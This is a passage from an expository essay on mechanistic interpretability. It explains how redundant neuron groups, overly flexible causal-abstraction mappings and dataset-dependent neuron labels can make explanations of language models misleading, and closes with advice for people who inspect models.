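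Further interventions can sometimes settle whether an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone is enough, so looking for the smallest circuit gives two answers. But if A alone explained the system, switching A off would stop it from working. It keeps working because of B, so an explanation that names only A is wrong about the system as a whole.

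Yavuz found similar redundancy in language models answering two-step questions. One question led from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Giving 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B the values they had on a question about the hero changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", but changing only four of them had the same effect. On other questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model. These results are evidence against a single essential group of neurons, but they are what one might expect from a memory that spreads each item over many units.

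### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They choose a part of the network to stand for each of the algorithm's intermediate results, copy that part's values from one run into another, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The method depends on how they map the network's vectors to the algorithm's intermediate results, and they usually allow only linear mappings.

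Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the method becomes too permissive if it allows any reversible mapping. Every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions such as that different inputs never produce identical vectors. A sufficiently complicated mapping can use every detail of the network to rearrange its vectors to fit whatever the algorithm requires. By the same reasoning, someone who allows any mapping could find a store and a matching rule even in a network that calculates its answers.

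The researchers also tested this in practice, using an algorithm that works out the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose the right one. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. But the match broke down when the test sentences used names that weren't in the mapping's training data.

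*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof but replies that matching an algorithm is only a minimal requirement, and that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. In its example, a child has to say whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two answers agree. A child who uses a general idea of sameness should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, so a child who fails must have learned something narrower.

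Allowing only linear mappings makes false matches harder to find, but it can also hide real ones. For example, modular multiplication in small networks looked disorganised until someone relabelled the numbers by their exponents. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only where there is reason to think the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way yet to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

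### What this means for people who inspect models

Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraudulent, and a tool lists the five past payments with the most similar representations, all of them frauds. The list doesn't establish why the model flagged the payment, because the model might have responded to a single feature, such as a new recipient, without using any record of the five payments. An inspector could test this by changing the recipient to see whether the flag disappears, then changing other features the payment shares with the past ones. Showing that the model learned this response from the old payments would take a different test, such as retraining it without them.

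Lists of examples can also mislead about what a neuron does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly. For the same neuron, the top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset could have a different one. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of sentences, so a neuron can seem to stand for one simple concept when it responds to something more complicated. Someone who used only the first dataset might label the neuron as the entry for that concept and misjudge what it does on other text.

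Circuits can depend on the chosen examples too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping examples for others with equivalent meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. In Yavuz's experiments, a group of neurons that changed the answer to one two-step question usually had the same effect on rewordings of it, but much weaker effects on other questions. If someone concluded that the group found with a *Lion King* question was where the model looks up intermediate answers, a monitor that tracked only those neurons could miss the same kind of step in a question about the Eiffel Tower.
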